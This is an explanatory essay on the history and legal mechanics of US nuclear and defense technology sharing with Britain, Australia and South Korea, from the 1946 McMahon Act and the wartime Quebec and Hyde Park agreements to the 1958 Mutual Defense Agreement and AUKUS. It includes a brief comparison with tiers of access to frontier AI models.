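# Nuclear and defense technology sharing among close allies, from the US–UK agreement to AUKUS

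## What one state can hand another

States that lead in a weapons technology usually keep it secret but sometimes share it with an ally. The United States has done so with nuclear technology in three well-known cases. It has exchanged nuclear weapon designs with Britain under a 1958 agreement. It keeps nuclear bombs on the territory of several NATO allies. And through AUKUS, a partnership with Britain and Australia announced in 2021, it has agreed to provide submarine reactors to Australia, which has no nuclear weapons.

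The US Department of Energy, in *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024), calls the arrangement with Britain the most comprehensive of its kind that the United States has. Apart from AUKUS, Britain is also the only country the United States works with on naval reactors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AUKUS Nuclear Cooperation* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress.

Other allies that look almost as close have had to wait or do without. South Korea, an American treaty ally since 1953, wants nuclear-powered submarines, and President Trump backs the idea. Formal talks on carrying out the two presidents' 2025 summit agreements opened on June 2, 2026 (Park, *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines*, 2026). In November Seoul's procurement agency approved a plan to start work in 2027 and field the first boat in the late 2030s. The United States still had not promised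 fuel, and *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval* (Bahk, 2026) reports only one vice-ministerial consultation on the matter.

What a state shares with an ally therefore depends on what the ally asks for as well as how close the two are. South Korea plans to build its own submarine and needs uranium to fuel it. Australia is to receive reactors that it may not open. Britain bought a reactor in 1958, along with the knowledge to build more. These arrangements leave the recipients with very different abilities and the supplier with very different means of reversing its decision.

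A state can share at least five things with an ally: design information, nuclear material, working equipment, weapons that the ally hosts but the supplier keeps custody of, and revocable access to a service. Some of these distinctions also appear in the Atomic Energy Act, the main US nuclear statute, which has separate provisions for military reactor data, reactors and the material that goes into them.

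### The weapon and its materials

Nuclear weapons draw energy from fission, in which a heavy nucleus splits into two lighter ones and releases neutrons that split others. A simple atomic bomb uses fission alone. In a thermonuclear weapon, a fission explosion sets off a second stage in which light nuclei fuse, and the yield can be far larger. The glossary of the US Department of Defense's *The Nuclear Weapons Handbook 2020* distinguishes the warhead, which contains the nuclear explosive, from the delivery system that carries it, such as a submarine with its missiles. Because the two are separate, a government can sell an ally the missile without the warhead.

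The fission fuel in a bomb is plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a state extracts it by reprocessing the spent fuel. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent U-235, the isotope that enrichment plants concentrate. Uranium counts as highly enriched at 20 percent U-235, and American officials call it weapons-grade at 90 percent. Enrichment and reprocessing are therefore the two industrial routes to a bomb, and suppliers guard both technologies.

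Many modern warheads also need tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Weapon designers use it for "boosting", in which a little fusion inside the fission stage makes the fission faster and more complete, so a smaller warhead can produce a stronger fission explosion. The fusion itself adds only about 1 percent to the energy, according to *Nuclear Weapons 101*, a primer from Columbia University's K=1 Project.

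A naval reactor runs the same chain reaction slowly and under control to make steam that propels the ship. It needs no air, so a nuclear submarine does not have to come up to recharge its batteries as a diesel boat does. In *Benefits of nuclear powered submarines*, a committee of the Parliament of Australia wrote that the food on board limits how long a patrol can last. The committee heard conflicting evidence on whether nuclear submarines are also quieter than diesel ones.

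These reactors are sensitive mostly because of their fuel. The Federation of American Scientists (2019) puts the enrichment of US naval fuel at 93 to 97 percent, which is above the weapons-grade threshold. Australian officials told the parliamentary committee that the fuel in a submarine reactor can't be used in a weapon in its existing form, and that converting it would require chemical plants that Australia neither has nor wants. That is a real barrier, but it would be less reassuring in a country with a larger nuclear industry.

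### The treaty and the export licence

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967 (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*). Those states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever", and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make them. The second promise doesn't cover help to other nuclear-weapon states, so the United States may help Britain, which met the 1967 cutoff, with warhead design, but may not give it a finished warhead. It may do neither for Australia or South Korea, which are non-nuclear-weapon states.

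Members without nuclear weapons accept safeguards, meaning inspections and material accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the treaty, these cover "peaceful nuclear activities". A submarine reactor is military but not a weapon, so neither the ban nor the ordinary inspections cover it. Under Article 14 of the standard safeguards agreement, the state instead negotiates a special arrangement for the naval fuel, intended to keep anyone from diverting it to bombs. Australia began such talks in March 2023, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *New AUKUS agreement signed*. South Korea gave notice that it wanted to begin its own in September 2026, as The Korea Times reported in *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026).

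Treaties bind governments, but companies own much of the technology, so governments control its export through licensing. A firm must get official permission before it sends listed goods or technical data abroad, and the permission often names the end user and restricts onward transfer. Even e-mailing a drawing can count as an export. Firms usually still need this permission when their governments have agreed to share the technology. In 1958 the US government promised to authorize "a person", in practice a company, to sell Britain a submarine reactor, rather than to sell the reactor itself.

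### Drawings

An ally that receives only the drawings for a nuclear submarine can study a working design, avoid some dead ends, and plan the training and shipyards it will need, but the drawings alone don't give it a working submarine. According to the US Department of Energy's *Powering the Navy*, two American laboratories with nearly 8,000 staff work on naval propulsion alone, heavy reactor components take four to eight years to manufacture, and six shipyards with about 70,000 employees build and maintain the ships. Design information is most useful to a state that already has comparable laboratories, factories or shipyards. The first AUKUS agreement, in force from 2022, covered only information, so it allowed Australia to prepare for a submarine but not to receive any reactor parts.

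It is almost impossible for a state to take back information it has shared. *Agreement for cooperation related to Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (2024), the AUKUS agreement published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, gives each party a right to demand the "return or destruction" of information if another party breaks or ends the agreement. Officials can shred paper and wipe disks, but they cannot make an engineer forget how a pump works, and it is hard to see how anyone would verify that the last copy had gone. The supplier can do little more than withhold the next design and hold the recipient to its promise not to pass the old one on.

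### Fuel

A state with its own reactor can skip enrichment if another state supplies the fuel. South Korea hopes to reach roughly this position. Its officials want a military agreement under the Atomic Energy Act and cite AUKUS as a precedent. However, Australia is getting fuel already sealed inside a reactor, while South Korea would presumably load the fuel into a reactor of its own. If so, South Korea is asking for less technology than Australia is getting, but the handling of nuclear material would be more sensitive.

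Whether a supplier can undo a transfer of material depends on how long the material lasts. Tritium has a half-life of 12.3 years, so the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026), which maintains the American warheads, has to replenish it continually. After ten years, an ally would have about 57 percent of a delivery left. A supplier of tritium can therefore withdraw its help by not sending more. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium decay so slowly that ending deliveries would not meaningfully reduce what the ally already has.

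Submarine fuel used to need frequent replacement, much as tritium does, because reactors burned through it. The first American submarine core lasted about 62,000 miles, and modern cores last more than a million. The 1958 agreement, printed in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy* (1959), provided for American replacement cores for only ten years, after which Britain would have to ask again or make its own. Since the Virginia class, the current American attack submarine, the US Navy has used cores designed to last the whole life of the boat, 33 years or more, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Life of the Ship Reactors and Accelerated Testing*. The longer life makes the reactor easier to seal, but because the recipient never needs more fuel, the supplier loses its simplest means of pressure.

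Supplying fuel, unlike sharing drawings, also reduces the supplier's own stock. The United States stopped producing highly enriched uranium in 1992 and fuels its naval reactors with material from old warheads. In *Low-Enriched Uranium for Naval Reactors* (2021), the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation expected that stock to meet the navy's needs until 2060. Any reactor core the United States supplies to an ally draws on the same stock.

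### A sealed reactor and a complete boat

Working equipment lets the recipient use something it could not have designed or made. The AUKUS agreement allows Britain and the United States to sell Australia nuclear fuel inside "complete, welded Power Units", and it forbids Australia to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel for naval propulsion. Australia may run the reactor but may not open, copy or refuel it. The 1958 sale to Britain covered similar equipment, one complete propulsion plant, but also entitled Britain to the classified information necessary for its "design, manufacture and operation", which would allow Britain to build the next one itself.

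A state that receives a sealed reactor must still build the submarine around it. Australia will have to learn to do this for the later boats it plans to build at Osborne in South Australia, which will use power units from abroad. It avoids this task with its first boats, which are to be complete Virginia-class submarines bought from the United States. But before the first one arrives, Australia must be "sovereign ready", which the Australian Submarine Agency's *Nuclear Stewardship and Waste* (2024) defines as able to own, operate, maintain and regulate the submarines safely. Australia must also eventually dispose of the spent fuel, and in 2024 it had not chosen a place for it.

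US law requires the agreement for a submarine transfer to include a right to demand the return of material and equipment if, for example, the recipient explodes a nuclear device or abandons its IAEA safeguards. The 1958 agreement with Britain, as signed, contains no such right. Even with that right, a submarine with a foreign crew will return only if that crew's government sends it back. The supplier's main leverage is its control of spare parts, repairs and technical advice. Withholding these can take months or years to stop the system working, and until then the recipient can have operational independence, the ability to use the system without asking permission.

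### Weapons on loan of place

An ally can host another state's nuclear weapons without possessing them. American bombs in Europe stay in American custody, meaning physical and legal control, even where the host's own aircraft would carry them in war. The host gains a visible American commitment and some part in the planning, but it cannot decide on its own to use the bombs. Washington can withdraw them whenever it likes, though its allies would all notice.

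From 2027, up to four American Virginia-class submarines and one British Astute-class submarine are to operate in rotation from HMAS Stirling, a naval base in Western Australia, according to the Australian Submarine Agency's *International agreements*. The arrangement involves no nuclear weapons. Australia will get practice in looking after nuclear-powered submarines, but the United States and Britain will keep command of their own boats.

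### A ride aboard, and a model behind an interface

Under revocable access, the recipient can use something without possessing it. By late 2024, six Australian officers had finished their training and were working aboard American Virginia-class submarines, and three more were serving on British Astute-class submarines. Their hosts can put them ashore at the next port, but the officers keep what they have learned, so even this most reversible form of sharing cannot be fully undone.

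Access to artificial intelligence mostly takes this form. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the British defense institute RUSI, distinguishes closed models, which users reach only through a chat product or a programming interface, from open ones, whose weights anyone may download. The weights are the numbers a model has learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable computers. The paper describes a scale of access for outside safety testers that also works for governments. It starts with sending queries and reading the answers, then adds a partial view of the model's internal workings, and ends with full access to weights, architecture and training data.

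An ally that only sends queries to an AI model is like a guest aboard another state's submarine. The developer can close the account immediately, but the ally keeps the answers it has already received, including any software the model wrote or security flaws it found. Model weights are harder to compare to one form of nuclear sharing. Like a complete submarine, they work on delivery, provided the recipient has the computers to run them. But they are as easy to copy as a drawing and never need refueling, and a supplier that wanted them back would have to take the recipient's word that no copy remained.

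## Secrecy by law: the McMahon Act and the wartime promises it overrode

A state cannot take back information that an ally has learned, so the United States began its peacetime nuclear policy by trying to keep nuclear information at home. In August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act after Brien McMahon, the Connecticut senator who introduced it. Its main purpose was to move the nuclear program from the Army's wartime Manhattan Project to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. But it also cut Britain off from nuclear information, even though British scientists had helped develop the first bombs and the British government held two papers signed by Roosevelt promising nuclear cooperation.

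### Restricted Data

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a legal category called Restricted Data. It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material such as plutonium or enriched uranium, and using that material to generate power. Data left the category only if the Atomic Energy Commission determined that publishing it would not harm the common defense and security. Information about power reactors and bombs alike was therefore secret by default, without anyone having to classify it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information* traces these rules to the Manhattan Project's rigid controls, which Congress continued.

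The Act made no exception for allies. It barred any exchange of information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared, by joint resolution, that effective international safeguards existed. The criminal penalties covered anyone who passed on Restricted Data to secure an advantage for "any foreign nation", including Britain. The Act did not exempt data that British scientists had produced during the war. Other sections barred the Commission from giving fissionable material to any foreign government and kept the ban on exporting weapons.

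The Act's death penalty applied only to someone who meant to injure the United States, and only if the jury recommended it. An American engineer who gave a British colleague a reactor drawing to help Britain risked up to 20 years in prison and a $20,000 fine. If the engineer merely had reason to believe the drawing would benefit Britain, the maximum was ten years and $10,000.

### What Roosevelt and Truman had signed

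Britain had been ahead at first. In July 1941 a committee of senior British scientists explained how to build a uranium bomb, and by September Churchill's government had decided to pursue one. Roosevelt then proposed a joint project, but the British showed no enthusiasm, according to the historian Andrew Brown in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. A year later Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers even for a pilot enrichment plant. The Manhattan Project was growing fast, and its leaders were reluctant to let British scientists in. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, worried that Britain's early research was "a dwindling asset".

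Roosevelt and Churchill ended the standoff with the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), which they signed on August 19 of that year. They wanted to finish the bomb as early as possible and thought it wasteful to build large plants on both sides of the Atlantic in wartime. The agreement, which refers to the project by its British code name, Tube Alloys, has five clauses:

1. Neither country would ever use the bomb against the other.
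2. Neither would use it against anyone else without the other's consent.
3. Neither would give third parties information about the project without the other's consent.
4. The American president would set the terms on which Britain shared in any postwar industrial or commercial advantages, because the United States was carrying most of the production.
5. A Combined Policy Committee in Washington, with three American members, two British and one Canadian, would agree on the program of work, allocate scarce materials and settle disputes.

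The fifth clause also set the rules for exchanging information. Committee members and their immediate advisers could discuss everything, and scientists could talk freely to those working on the same part of the problem. Exchange on the design, construction and operation of large plants, however, depended on ad hoc arrangements that would help finish the project sooner. Britain would lack such plants after the war, and the agreement contained no explicit promise about peacetime exchange.

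Churchill got that promise a year later, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York. In an aide-mémoire, a short note of what they had agreed, they wrote that full collaboration "for military and commercial purposes" should continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments agreed to end it. Brown writes that Roosevelt never disclosed the note to any member of his government. But a few days later he told Vannevar Bush, his chief scientific adviser, that he favored complete interchange with the British after the war. In a memorandum that the State Department later published, Bush wrote that Roosevelt's remarks were "very general indeed" but "went very far".

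After Roosevelt died in April 1945, the responsible American officials had no authenticated text of the note, so Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had to ask the British for one. In *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, Churchill enclosed a photograph of it that a trusted officer had flown out from London. According to a handwritten remark on the British copy, Admiral Leahy, Roosevelt's chief of staff, had once received a copy to hand to Churchill's scientific adviser.

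Truman added his own promise in November 1945, when he met Clement Attlee, the new British prime minister, and Mackenzie King of Canada in Washington. In a public declaration on November 15, the three leaders offered to exchange basic science with any nation that did the same and proposed a United Nations commission to control atomic energy. But they were "not convinced" that it was wise to spread detailed industrial know-how before enforceable safeguards existed (Truman Library, 1945). The next day they signed a private memorandum of a few lines that called for "full and effective cooperation" among their three countries and left the details to the Combined Policy Committee.

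The committee never filled in those details. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, an internal State Department history by Gordon Arneson, describes two obstacles. The UN Charter requires members to register their international agreements, so a new deal would have become public while Washington was promoting international control. Britain had also announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium, and American officials doubted the wisdom of building such plants in a country so exposed to attack. By April 15, 1946, the committee was deadlocked.

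Attlee and Truman then argued over this by telegram. Truman replied on April 20 that nobody had told him the memorandum obliged the United States to help build another atomic plant, and that he would not have signed it if they had. *Control of Atomic Weapons*, an instalment of his memoirs, prints the reply. Attlee answered on June 7 that Britain had left the large plants to the Americans during the war "in the confident belief" that it would share in the knowledge gained. He added that joint control of uranium, which suited Washington, was continuing. Truman did not reply, because Congress was about to settle the matter.

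Truman was right that the Quebec Agreement did not provide for sharing plant designs in peacetime. His case was weaker on the Hyde Park aide-mémoire, which covered both military and commercial work after the war. The parts of his letter that he published do not address the aide-mémoire.

### How the bill changed

McMahon's bill originally offered the prospect of some international exchange of scientific information. In February 1946 the public learned that a Soviet spy network had been operating in Canada. One of those caught was Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked in the joint project's Montreal laboratory and went to prison for passing on secrets. According to Brown, the news came at a critical point in the bill's passage and helped opponents of any exchange. Section 10 of the bill, originally titled "Dissemination of Information", became "Control of Information".

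The House passed its version by 265 votes to 79 on July 20, according to the online history *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, and both chambers agreed on a compromise six days later. Congress kept some of the earlier intention in the final text, still listing reciprocal sharing of industrial information as an eventual aim and instructing the Commission to encourage the free exchange of scientific ideas.

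McMahon did not know about the Quebec Agreement when he wrote the bill. Churchill showed it to him at the British Embassy in Washington on January 8, 1952. In April 1954, after McMahon had died, Churchill told the House of Commons that the senator had answered, "If we had seen this agreement there would have been no MacMahon Act" (Hansard, 1954). Churchill had a motive to repeat the remark, because he was in a bitter party quarrel about who had lost Britain its rights. He also quoted a public statement in which McMahon confirmed that nobody had disclosed the nature of the agreements to his Senate committee. That statement is good evidence of what the senators didn't know, but it doesn't establish that they would have written a different law.

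Had Congress known about the Quebec Agreement in 1946, it might still have kept the secrecy rules, and might have demanded an end to the agreement as well. When leading members learned of the agreement in 1947, they were alarmed that the United States needed British consent to use its own bomb. Robert Lovett, a senior State Department official at the time, later recalled that Senators Vandenberg and Hickenlooper had urged "most strongly" that the government get rid of the clause, according to a State Department record of a White House meeting.

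It is hard to blame the silence on one person. Truman knew of the agreement while the bill was before Congress, since Attlee's telegrams kept citing it. Attlee said in 1954 that he had no reason to suspect that the American government had not told its own senators. The British War Cabinet had been little better informed. Attlee recalled that ministers heard only that there was some agreement with the Americans, and Churchill did not dispute this (Hansard, April 13, 1954). Still, one member of Parliament reminded the Commons in 1951 that he had given it certain details of the Quebec deal in October 1945 (Hansard, 1951).

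### Ore in exchange for information

Britain still had uranium ore, which the Americans badly wanted. During the war the two governments had set up a joint agency to buy the ore, much of it from the Belgian Congo, and in July 1946 they agreed to split new supplies equally for the time being. Britain had no plants to use its half and was building up a large stock, while the American program was running short.

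The British also felt cheated. In June 1947 Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, told the American ambassador that people in London thought Washington had not kept to the Quebec or Hyde Park agreements. The ambassador replied that the law prohibited a full exchange, as he reported in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State*.

That November, after consulting the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the program for Congress, American officials reopened negotiations. According to Arneson, they wanted to tidy up the wartime agreements, use Britain's uranium stockpile, secure a satisfactory share of Congolese ore, limit what Britain could store in future, and gain British support in talks with South Africa about its uranium. Giving Britain more information was not among the aims he lists.

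The United States, Britain and Canada reached a deal on January 7, 1948. They called it a modus vivendi, or working arrangement, and recorded it in the minutes of the Combined Policy Committee instead of signing a treaty.

| | Before the deal | After the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the bomb | Each country needed the other's consent | Britain had no formal say |
| Uranium ore | Equal split of new supplies | The United States took most of it, including all Congolese ore for two years, and could draw on British stocks |
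| Technical information | Very little since the war ended | Exchange in nine agreed areas, as far as each country's law permitted |
| Postwar commercial benefits | On terms set by the American president | No such restriction |

The nine areas included health and safety, radioisotopes, the detection of distant nuclear explosions and the design of natural-uranium reactors, but not weapon design. Churchill later accused Attlee's government of trading away its military rights to regain the commercial ones. Attlee flatly denied any such bargain.

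It was a poor exchange for Britain. The Americans received a measurable quantity of ore, while Washington could later adjust how much information it gave Britain in return. The ore gave Britain real leverage, but Britain could use it only once. Arneson acknowledged that the United States had been more restrictive than the British would have liked and had consistently got most of the available uranium. Losing its say over the use of the bomb was perhaps less serious for Britain than it seems, since Britain could not have stopped an American president who chose to ignore it.

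The Soviet Union was probably well informed about the bargaining. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1947) list a "Mr. Maclean" in the secretariat on December 10. This was Donald Maclean, a Soviet agent who handled atomic energy at the British embassy from 1944 to 1948. Brown recounts that Maclean also told the committee that Britain was going to build atomic weapons.

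### Fuchs and the end of the talks

After the first Soviet nuclear test ended the American monopoly in 1949, Britain asked for complete collaboration, including on weapons. Washington had not yet decided how much to share. The Pentagon doubted that Britain was a safe place for atomic plants and favored a plan in which the British would send plutonium to America to be made into bombs.

In February 1950 the British authorities arrested Klaus Fuchs, the head of theoretical physics at Harwell, their atomic research center. During the war he had worked at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, and he confessed to giving the Soviets information on fission and thermonuclear bombs. Dean Acheson, then secretary of state, later wrote that the talks went into "a deep freezer from which they did not emerge in my time".

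Fuchs's confession ended the talks on going beyond the modus vivendi. Brown's claim that it also terminated the modus vivendi itself seems too strong, because Arneson, apparently writing for the Bermuda conference of 1953, described the arrangement as still in force. Brown thinks the talks had only a small chance of success anyway, because the Americans had already got what they wanted in 1948.

A few months after Maclean fled to the Soviet Union in 1951, Congress nevertheless loosened the law for the first time. *Public Law 235* (1951) allowed the Commission to share data on refining uranium, developing reactors and producing fissionable material, but still not on weapon design. The Commission had to agree unanimously and judge that the receiving country's security standards were adequate. The president had to approve in writing, and the Joint Committee had to have 30 days' notice.

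### Was the Act a response to spies?

The revelations from Canada probably affected the wording of the Act, as the new title of section 10 suggests. But the flow of information had stopped before the public heard about the spies. In his June 1946 telegram, Attlee complained that the Americans had told Britain at the end of the war that it would get no more information until there were new arrangements. The declaration of November 1945 had already ruled out sharing industrial know-how until there were safeguards, though this is slightly weaker evidence because the three leaders knew privately about the Canadian network by then.

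Truman gave other reasons when he refused to help with a British plant in April 1946. He did not want to undercut the United Nations talks a few months after calling for them, and he thought a plant in Britain would be unwise for both countries. Fuchs and Maclean cannot have influenced the Act, because nobody had discovered their spying yet. Espionage made an already restrictive law stricter, but it probably did more to shape what followed. The 1946 Act contained no test of an ally's security because it did not allow sharing with any ally. By 1951 Congress was willing to share a little, and wanted to know whether the recipient could keep a secret.

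### Did the Act produce the British bomb, or delay it?

The idea of a British bomb predated the Act. Churchill's government decided to pursue one in 1941, and Attlee's began contingency planning for plutonium production in September 1945, almost a year before Truman signed the Act. Holmes (2016), in *The collapse and resurrection of the Anglo-American nuclear relationship, 1945-1958*, quotes cabinet papers from December 1946 in which Attlee said that Britain would not "acquiesce in an American monopoly" if international control failed. Bevin made the same argument in January 1947, saying "We've got to have the bloody Union Jack on top of it," when a small group of ministers secretly approved the weapons program without the main economic ministers.

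The Act did close off the alternatives. In 1946 the British had asked the United States either to supply them with atomic weapons or to give them the data to start making their own. After August it could legally do neither, and the UN talks were making little progress. It is doubtful that American generosity would have kept Britain from developing its own weapons. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had warned him in 1941 that however much he trusted his neighbor, he was "very much averse to putting myself completely at his mercy". When Churchill returned to office ten years later and wondered whether Britain needed its own bombs, Cherwell again persuaded him that it did.

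The claim that the Act delayed Britain is more convincing, though nobody can say by how much. Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952, nearly six years after deciding to build it. Attlee had wanted American plant information because it would have solved British engineering problems faster. But Truman had refused to share it before the Act passed, so some of the delay would have happened anyway. Congress then made the refusal hard to reverse, even for a president who wanted to.

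The effect of this secrecy was plainer with the hydrogen bomb. The United States tested a thermonuclear device at Eniwetok atoll in November 1952. According to Churchill, the first authoritative account of the results came in a speech that Congressman Sterling Cole gave in Chicago in February 1954. British newspapers carried brief reports of the speech, and Churchill told the Commons that he was "astonished" at some of the facts in it.

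### A president's signature and a vote in Congress

Section 8 of the Act allowed a treaty approved by the Senate, or an agreement that Congress approved after the Act became law, to override any conflicting provision. The wartime agreements made at Quebec and Hyde Park could not qualify because they were older than the Act and no legislator in either country had voted on them. Hansard records Churchill telling the Commons that the Quebec Agreement was so secret that the question of ratification "did not arise", and in the same answer he called it solemn, formal and official. It was all three, and Roosevelt might well have honored it, but he died, his successor read the commitments narrowly, and the senators who wrote the law had never heard of them.

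By 1948, American officials had learned to tell Congress about such agreements. In a draft of his remarks to the Joint Committee, published by the State Department, Lovett said he was very happy that this time the committee's members, the military chiefs and the White House all knew what the government was agreeing to. The modus vivendi promised Britain far less than Hyde Park had, but it lasted longer. Although Congress knew about it, the arrangement could not authorize anything that the Act prohibited. In April 1954, Churchill had to tell the Commons that Britain had no agreement with the United States on the design or production of atomic weapons.

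Only Congress could loosen the McMahon Act's restrictions. It widened the exceptions in 1954 and allowed the sharing of weapon design information with Britain in 1958. An ally has to wait longer for a commitment made in law than for a president's promise, because the president cannot grant it alone. Once made, the commitment stays in force unless Congress passes another law to repeal it.

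## Exchange between states that already have the weapon: the 1958 agreement

In September 1958 American officials gave British scientists blueprints of thermonuclear warheads. By then Britain had worked out how to build a hydrogen bomb largely on its own. American law would have forbidden sharing the blueprints four years earlier, but Congress had since changed it twice. The second change led to the US–UK Mutual Defense Agreement of July 1958, under which the two countries still exchange weapon designs, reactor technology and nuclear material.

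### The 1954 Act and the argument over submarines

In the early 1950s the United States was planning to defend Europe with nuclear weapons that its allies knew very little about. A policy paper printed in the U.S. Department of State's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954, National Security Affairs* lists the reasons for telling them more. Better-informed allies could plan their own defense, and they would be more ready to act with the United States in a crisis, which would give the United States "greater freedom of action to use atomic weapons". The paper also mentions the need to maintain the supply of uranium ore.

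Eisenhower signed a new Atomic Energy Act on August 30, 1954. According to his *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (1954), it allowed the government to give allies the data they needed to train with atomic weapons, defend themselves against them and judge what an enemy could do. A British bomber crew could now learn the size and weight of an American bomb it might one day carry. But Congress still barred sharing any data that would reveal important information about the design or manufacture of a weapon's nuclear components. The American and British governments signed an agreement on these terms in June 1955.

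The Act was less clear about submarines. It let the Atomic Energy Commission share data on "reactor development", and in January 1956 the attorney general advised that the government could negotiate with Britain on submarine propulsion. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was unhappy, and its chairman, Clinton Anderson, wrote to Eisenhower in July. Anderson (1956) accepted that officials had acted in good faith and attributed the dispute to "honest differences of opinion" about the Act. He did not object to sharing the design of a small "package power" reactor, because it also had civilian uses.

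### From Suez to the Declaration of Common Purpose

Relations between the two governments broke down a few months later. Britain and France, in secret agreement with Israel, invaded Egypt to retake the Suez Canal, and Eisenhower used financial pressure to make them stop. Anthony Eden resigned as prime minister in January 1957. Eisenhower quickly invited Eden's successor, Harold Macmillan, to a conference in Bermuda, where they agreed in principle in March to base American Thor missiles in Britain.

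Meanwhile Britain was testing hydrogen bombs in the Pacific. The thermonuclear devices it exploded in May and June 1957 yielded about 0.3 and 0.2 megatons, well short of what their designers wanted. On November 8 a redesigned bomb produced 1.8 megatons.

By then Eisenhower had promised to seek a change in the law. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, which suggested that its missiles could soon reach American cities. Macmillan wrote to Eisenhower within a week and flew to Washington later that month. In their Declaration of Common Purpose, issued on October 25, Eisenhower promised to ask Congress for amendments that would let American scientists work closely with those of Britain and other friendly countries. But he told Macmillan privately that about four applications were too secret to pool unless the Soviets already knew of them, and he thought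 they knew of two.

The successful test in November therefore can't explain Eisenhower's promise, though it probably made Congress easier to persuade. Macmillan thought Congress might still refuse. When a reactor at Windscale that made plutonium for British bombs caught fire on October 10, he played down the accident, partly because he feared that full disclosure would lead Congress to reject the new law.

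When Macmillan returned to Washington in June 1958, John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, described the Joint Committee's amendments as "satisfactory though not quite what we had wanted", according to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Time was short, so the two sides had decided to start expert talks before the amendments became law.

### Three levels of sharing

Eisenhower signed the amendments, *Public Law 85-479* (1958), on July 2. They changed two main sections of the Atomic Energy Act. Section 144 governs what Americans may tell another country, and section 91 governs what they may sell, lease or lend to it. Both are still in force, under the U.S. Code title *The Public Health and Welfare*. Together they set out levels of sharing, with a stricter test for the highest.

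| Recipient | Information (section 144) | Equipment and material (section 91) |
|---|---|---|
| An ally that makes "substantial and material contributions" to mutual defense | Data needed for defense plans, training, assessing enemies and making delivery systems that fit American weapons | Non-nuclear parts of weapon systems, if they would not significantly help the ally design or build weapons |
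| The same kind of ally | Data on the research, development or design of military reactors | Military reactors and the nuclear material for them |
| An ally that has also made "substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons" | Weapon data necessary to improve the ally's own weapons | Non-nuclear parts of the weapons themselves, and nuclear material for use in weapons |

At every level the president must determine that the cooperation will promote the common defense and "will not constitute an unreasonable risk" to it. The two governments must also sign an agreement and submit it to Congress. When Belgium asked for the lowest level of cooperation in 1962, the agreement had to remain before the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy for 60 days, according to the committee's *International Agreements for Cooperation*.

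Congress also settled the argument over submarines. It changed "reactor development" to "civilian reactor development" in the older part of section 144, so that officials could no longer use that part to share military reactors, and it wrote a separate provision for those. The U.S. Code does not require an ally to have made progress with nuclear weapons before receiving military reactors or their fuel, so an ally with no nuclear weapons can qualify, as Australia later did.

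Most NATO allies that signed agreements stayed at the lowest level. West Germany, the Netherlands, Turkey and Greece signed theirs in 1959 and Italy early in 1961, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy heard when it considered a similar agreement with France that year. These countries were preparing to use American weapons in a war, so they needed to know how to handle them but not how to make them.

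The statute does not define "substantial progress", but the Joint Committee set a strict definition in its report on the bill. The ally had to be able to make a variety of weapons on its own, with the laboratories, factories, test site and trained staff to do so. Theoretical knowledge and a few test explosions were not enough. In July 1959 the committee reaffirmed its strict definition and its worry about the spread of nuclear weapons, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in France*. Congress had named no country in the law, but only Britain met the definition.

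### The agreement, article by article

The two governments signed the Mutual Defense Agreement on July 3, 1958, a day after the amendments became law. Eisenhower made the necessary findings the same day. His *Memorandum Concerning Proposed Agreement With the United Kingdom* (1958) noted that Britain had made substantial progress and approved the transfer of one submarine propulsion plant with enough nuclear material to run it for ten years. The agreement came into force on August 4. Its text, the UK Government's *Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defence Purposes* (1958), has twelve articles and fills fewer than eight pages.

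**Information.** Under Article II, the two governments jointly decide what information they need to exchange on defense plans, training, enemy capabilities, delivery systems and military reactors. For weapon design, the supplier alone decides, after consulting the other government, whether the information is necessary to improve the recipient's weapons, so Britain has no right to an American design.

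**The submarine reactor.** Under Article III, Britain paid the Atomic Energy Commission's published domestic price for the enriched uranium and took on all liability for the submarine's propulsion plant once it had left the United States. Britain could have the spent fuel reprocessed in America, and the two countries exchanged classified information on building and running a reprocessing plant. Reprocessing technology is sensitive, but Britain had been extracting its own plutonium for years.

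The American company Westinghouse supplied the reactor for HMS *Dreadnought*, which entered service with the Royal Navy in 1963. That single sale, and the knowledge that came with it, enabled Britain to start its own naval reactor industry, and the next British nuclear submarine, HMS *Valiant*, followed in 1966 with a reactor built in Britain.

Article V forbids either country to transfer atomic weapons to the other. The agreement's definition of a weapon excludes any separable means of carrying it, so the ban does not cover missiles, which Britain would soon want to buy. The recipient may use what it receives only for defense plans "in the mutual interests of the two countries", unless they agree on a civil use. Under Article IV, the supplier does not guarantee that its information is accurate or complete.

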